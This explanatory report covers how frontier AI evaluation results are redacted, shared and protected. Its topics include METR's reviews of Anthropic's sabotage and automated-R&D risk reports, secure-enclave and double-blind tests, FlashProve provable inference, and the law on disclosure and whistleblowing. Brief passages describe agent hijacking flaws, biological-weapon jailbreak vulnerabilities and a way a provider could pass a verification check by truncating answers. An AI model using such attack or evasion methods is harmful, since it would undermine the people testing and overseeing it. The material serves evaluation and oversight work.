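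### Telling a justified redaction from a convenient one

Outsiders cannot see redacted text, but reviewers who can see it have a useful set of questions to draw on from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

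Anthropic did well on that occasion. Its redactions, which covered matters such as how it filtered its training data, were small, and each was marked where it occurred. METR also asked for a public summary of one important point, how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic difference in ability between certain models, and the company added some of it to the final version.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same questions and found small faults that no outsider could have detected. Anthropic had made five redactions and said that four protected intellectual property. One of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself. None of this had much effect on METR's conclusions.

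| Document | What is missing | Importance to the conclusions | Outsider who saw the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | Small technical passages | Mostly low | METR |
| Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Five passages | Low | METR |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the most informative evidence | High | METR |
| White House records on the testing framework, September 2026 | Nearly everything of substance | Impossible to judge | None known |

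On this evidence, the White House records give the public the least reason for trust. Anthropic redacted far more in November than in March, but an outsider had at least read the whole document and could warn readers about the gap.

Companies can withhold information without marking a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerned an Anthropic report from February 2026. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report, but the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. During the later assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, and the public knows about the check only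 because METR disclosed it.

A company can also publish a true statement that is less informative than what it knows. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but not yet a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested "roughly two" as a better description. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

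Protecting secrets is a weak explanation for the August wording. A competitor could learn almost nothing from a ratio of 1.97 about how to achieve it, and Anthropic let METR publish the figure three months later. Anthropic did have an honest reason for caution, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it could have published that doubt along with the estimate.

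When a company reveals facts that embarrass it, that is also evidence that it doesn't hide all its bad news. The same August report disclosed that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not covered some use by contractors for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) described this as the most serious thing in the document, although most news coverage had led with a different risk.

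Readers of the redacted version cannot work out the motive for the November redactions from what Anthropic stood to gain, because it isn't clear which facts would have embarrassed the company. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Evidence of very fast progress might have pleased investors and alarmed legislators, while evidence of a bottleneck might have had the opposite effect.

Readers therefore depend heavily on METR, which has interests of its own. METR told readers that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. These disclosures make METR more credible, but they also show how much the public relies on a small group whose evidence it cannot check.

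## Ways to share results with less risk of a leak

Besides redacting a finished report, an evaluator can protect what a test reveals by limiting what it reports, when and to whom. It can also run the test so that neither side ever holds the other's secrets. Compared with redaction, these arrangements can let outsiders check more or leave less for a thief to steal.

### Reporting less

The evaluator of Heron 3, the fictional model that completed 31 of 40 intrusion tasks, could report only that the model crossed the threshold for extra safeguards. This pass-or-fail result would keep the tasks, the elicitation method and the size of the improvement private. A rival would still learn that the model crossed the threshold, and a network defender couldn't tell by how much.

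A range, such as "25 to 34 tasks", is more useful to defenders. But if the evaluator publishes a range for every new version, a rival can see when the model moves into a higher range and infer that its score is probably near the boundary.

An evaluator can also publish the number of weaknesses it found without explaining how to exploit them. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, all fixed before release. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a more detailed disclosure about OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two flaws that, in certain conditions, let an attacker remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user. Its attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. A criminal who read about those flaws after the fixes could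 no longer use them, but might look for similar ones in other companies' agents.

Pooled results hide individual scores, but a reader can sometimes recover one by comparing two reports. Suppose five developers' models average 50% on a hacking test, and the average rises to 55% when a sixth joins. If the first five scores haven't changed, the sixth model must have scored 6 × 55 − 5 × 50 = 80%.

Statisticians add random noise to published figures to hide each contributor's data, a technique called differential privacy. It works well for a census, where one person barely affects the total. With only four developers, one score can move the average by up to 25 percentage points, and enough noise to hide that would make the average almost useless. Removing a developer's name from a single result may not hide the source either, because experts may recognise the only model that could have achieved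 it.

### Waiting, or telling fewer people

How long to delay publication depends on the information. A headline score is fairly safe to publish at launch, and a weakness is much safer to describe once the developer has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Hurel and colleagues suggest adapting this kind of coordinated disclosure to AI testing. A valuable training method may stay sensitive for so long that no reasonable delay would help.

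Results can still leak while publication is delayed. In the earlier example of twenty independent recipients, the chance of at least one leak grows from under 1% in a week to almost 10% in three months. The evaluator should therefore delay sending out copies too, except to people who have to fix something. Setting the publication date in advance also helps, because a rival might otherwise take a long silence as a sign that the testers found something serious.

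Bilateral sharing with an ally keeps the number of recipients small. Thurnherr's framework allows it even for some information that an institute should withhold from the wider network. The main remaining danger is that the ally passes the information on. Intelligence services limit this danger by requiring the recipient to get the source's consent before sharing further, though the source still has to trust the recipient to ask.

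A tester that relies on one partner is also vulnerable if that partner stops cooperating. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, when Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, the British government could reply that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

Rules for the final report don't protect the conversations that lead up to it. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it kept daily communication channels open with its testing partners during critical phases, and that it found sustained work of this kind uncovers more complex vulnerabilities. But messages sent through these channels may contain the details that the testers later leave out of their report.

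### RUSI's controls

The RUSI report lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for each type of security risk.

- **Technical:** a tester's login expires automatically when the work ends. Nobody can then break in through a forgotten account, but the tester may already have saved confidential files.
- **Procedural:** the developer approves access only for people who need it for the task. This reduces the number of people who could leak, but an approved person can still be careless or dishonest.
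- **Contractual:** the evaluator must tell the developer about a breach. This can't prevent the leak, but it lets the developer start fixing an exposed weakness. It also makes it harder for an evaluator to deal with a leak quietly.

The list leaves out government evaluators, as do RUSI's risk ratings. In October 2026, AISI published an update on security changes to its testing environment and the work that remained.

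Hurel and colleagues assign every control to the developer or to both parties, and none to the evaluator alone. Some of these controls, such as logging sessions or reviewing patterns in the questions, could catch an evaluator trying to copy the model but would also let the developer see the test. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing methods of outside testing protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly.

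### The enclave trial

A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, is meant to protect both sides. It encrypts data even while working on it, so the machine's owner can't read the data. The hardware also produces a signed record, called an attestation, of the software running inside. Each party can check this record before sending in anything secret.

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They used public stand-ins for the real secrets: the old language model GPT-2, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a dataset of biology questions and answers. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how the trial worked:

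1. AISI put the biology questions on its own server, and Anthropic put the model on another. Each also provided a fake version with the same format.
2. The partners connected both servers to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which used an Nvidia H100 chip.
3. A researcher wrote the test code using the fake versions, then submitted it with rules for what could go in, what could come out and how it could run.
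4. AISI and Anthropic each reviewed the code and rules, and both had to approve them. They could also check the enclave's attestation.
5. The two servers sent the real questions and model to the enclave in encrypted form, and the enclave ran the approved code.
6. Only the researcher who had started the test received the results. The enclave then deleted the remaining data and shut down.

The set-up hid AISI's questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's model weights from AISI. However, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that Anthropic could see AISI's test code. The researcher could also see the model's architecture. With a real frontier model, these gaps could expose a tester's methods and some of the developer's process knowledge.

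Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. This was a very simple test. Someone trying to jailbreak a model bases each question on the last answer, so the two sides would need either repeated approvals or one broad approval that left more room for abuse.

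Larger models run on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of communication between chips could reveal proprietary information. They also note that earlier secure hardware had exploitable flaws.

Even with an enclave, the developer can refuse to approve a test, so Beers and Toner suggest laws that require developers to cooperate with important research.

### Testing Gemini without sharing the questions

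OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not protect any real secrets. The first tests to protect real secrets came in 2026, when AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used enclaves to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own.

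*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. OpenMined adds that Google could not see the model's answers either.

Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in a family that Google had already released, although Google described it as "frontier class". It ran on a single H100 chip, according to MINT Research. The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can protect real secrets from each other, but it does not show that the method is ready for the largest unreleased models.

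Google also owned the cloud computers, so the evaluators had to rely on Intel and Nvidia hardware to keep Google out of its own machines. MINT Research explains that encrypted hardware is not enough by itself, because an enclave normally protects one customer from an untrustworthy cloud provider. Here the model's owner and the evaluator also had to be protected from each other, so both needed control over the code and its output.

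Enclaves could eventually allow deeper tests. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which an auditor could record and alter a model's internal activity without taking the weights away. The system would restrict and monitor the data that leaves it.

### The result still leaves the enclave

An enclave protects the test questions and the model, but whoever receives the result can still forward it, lose it or have it stolen.

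Limiting the size of the output can at least prevent someone from smuggling out the weights. Forty pass-or-fail answers contain at most 40 bits of information, and a total score from 0 to 40 contains at most log<sub>2</sub> 41, or about 5.4 bits, while a frontier model's weights contain many billions. But even a single bit can be valuable, as in Ord's example of the atomic bomb. A full transcript is riskier because it could include a working attack.

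### Proving which model produced an answer

Cryptographic proofs can reduce what a tester needs to see. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to an answer, which lets anyone check, without seeing the weights, that the answer came from the committed model.

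FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that an auditor could use proofs to check whether the model in use is the one that outsiders evaluated. This would help detect a developer that gave testers one model and customers another. These proofs do not show that the model is safe, and they do not keep the test results secret.

The method is still expensive and incomplete. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports that Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with about 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token (a word or part of a word). FlashProve does not check random choices between possible tokens. It also accepts truncated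 replies, so a provider could remove a warning from the end of an answer and still pass the check.

FlashProve also has to replace the model's usual arithmetic with an exact integer version. On two sets of text, the most likely next token differed between the two versions 6.8% and 9.4% of the time. A small change in wording could matter in a safeguard test, so an evaluator would need to test the version that the provider runs.

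Some proof systems can leak the secret they are checking. Solberg warns that about 19,000 proofs from Sable could reveal a closed model's weights, so the current version suits only open-weight models. FlashProve is designed to hide the weights, but each commitment can cover at most 688,127 batches.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents another design, which aims to prove answers from commercial models without changing how providers run them. In calibration on five models, it never rejected a correct computation. The design still reveals some broad features of a model's structure.

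### Who can demand the information

Careful handling of test results is of limited use if anyone can obtain them through a records request. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request federal records. The Protect Democracy Project used it to seek the White House testing framework. Exemption 4, in 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(4), lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a company or other outside party.

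In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that a company's commercial information can be exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act without proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies at least when the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

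Exemption 4 protects documents that a developer supplies more clearly than scores that CAISI produces, because it covers only information the government obtained from someone else. CAISI might still be able to withhold a score that would reveal something the developer supplied. If CAISI runs a test under a cooperative research and development agreement, 15 U.S.C. § 3710a allows it to protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years.

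The exemption permits secrecy but does not require it. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and certain other business information without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and must lose their jobs. The act generally doesn't apply to private evaluators such as METR, so developers rely mainly on contracts with them.

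In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers AISI because it is part of a government department. Several exemptions could apply:

| Section | What it lets officials withhold | Must they weigh the public interest under the act? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Information whose release would harm foreign relations, or that another state supplied in confidence | Yes |
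| 41 | Information from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that could lead to a successful lawsuit | No, though courts consider it when deciding whether there is a breach |
| 43 | Trade secrets, or information likely to harm commercial interests if released | Yes |

AISI's own scores fit section 43 better than section 41, for much the same reason that CAISI's fit awkwardly under exemption 4. Section 27 could also cover results that CAISI shared in confidence, so sharing results with an ally doesn't automatically make them available to the ally's public.

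### Confidentiality and redaction

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities and others involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The limits on requesting and keeping data reduce the amount that can leak, but any regulator that holds the data can still suffer a breach.

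California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish certain safety documents, but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the redacted material for five years.

These rules would help someone check later whether a redaction was justified. They apply only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so they don't give the public a right to the material missing from METR's voluntary assessment of Anthropic.

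### When a leak is a crime

The US Economic Espionage Act creates two main offences. Section 1831 of title 18 covers stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent, and carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. Section 1832 covers stealing one for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner, while intending or knowing that the theft will harm the owner, and carries a maximum of ten years. This difference decided much of Linwei Ding's case, in which the theft convictions survived but the espionage convictions did not.

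Britain's equivalent offence is in section 2 of the National Security Act 2023. It covers someone who obtains, keeps or discloses a trade secret when they know, or should know, that they aren't authorised to. They must also be acting for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Giving a secret to a private foreign company isn't enough on its own.

A training method is more likely than a headline score to count as a trade secret, because its value depends more on staying unknown. The two American trade secret offences do not cover accidental leaks, so they do little to make a well-meaning tester more careful.

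### Protection for whistleblowers

Suppose again that an employee discovers that Heron 3's developer hid a dangerous test result. A US federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), protects the employee from trade-secret liability for telling an American government official or a lawyer in confidence, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection may not apply if no law required the developer to reveal the danger.

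SB 53 covers some of these cases. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the hidden result might be evidence of a violation. It also bans retaliation against employees responsible for critical safety risks who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but it does not give other employees the same protection.

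In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers from retaliation if they reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows, for example, a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. The rules are stricter for disclosures to the press, and a worker loses this protection if the disclosure is itself a crime.

| Who receives the hidden result | US trade-secret immunity | SB 53 protection from retaliation | UK employment protection |
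|---|---|---|---|
| A manager who can investigate | Not usually needed | Yes, for covered staff | Yes |
| CAISI | Yes, if reporting a suspected violation in confidence | Yes, for covered staff | Only under stricter conditions |
| AISI | No | No | Under simpler conditions only if ministers have listed it as an approved recipient |
| A newspaper | No | No | Only under stricter conditions |

The EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the act. Article 78 also preserves an exception in trade-secret law for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

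Government testers have separate rules. A CAISI employee can report wrongdoing to an inspector general or the US Office of Special Counsel, even if the law forbids publishing the information. A British official who leaks information covered by the Official Secrets Act 1989 cannot use the public interest as a defence.
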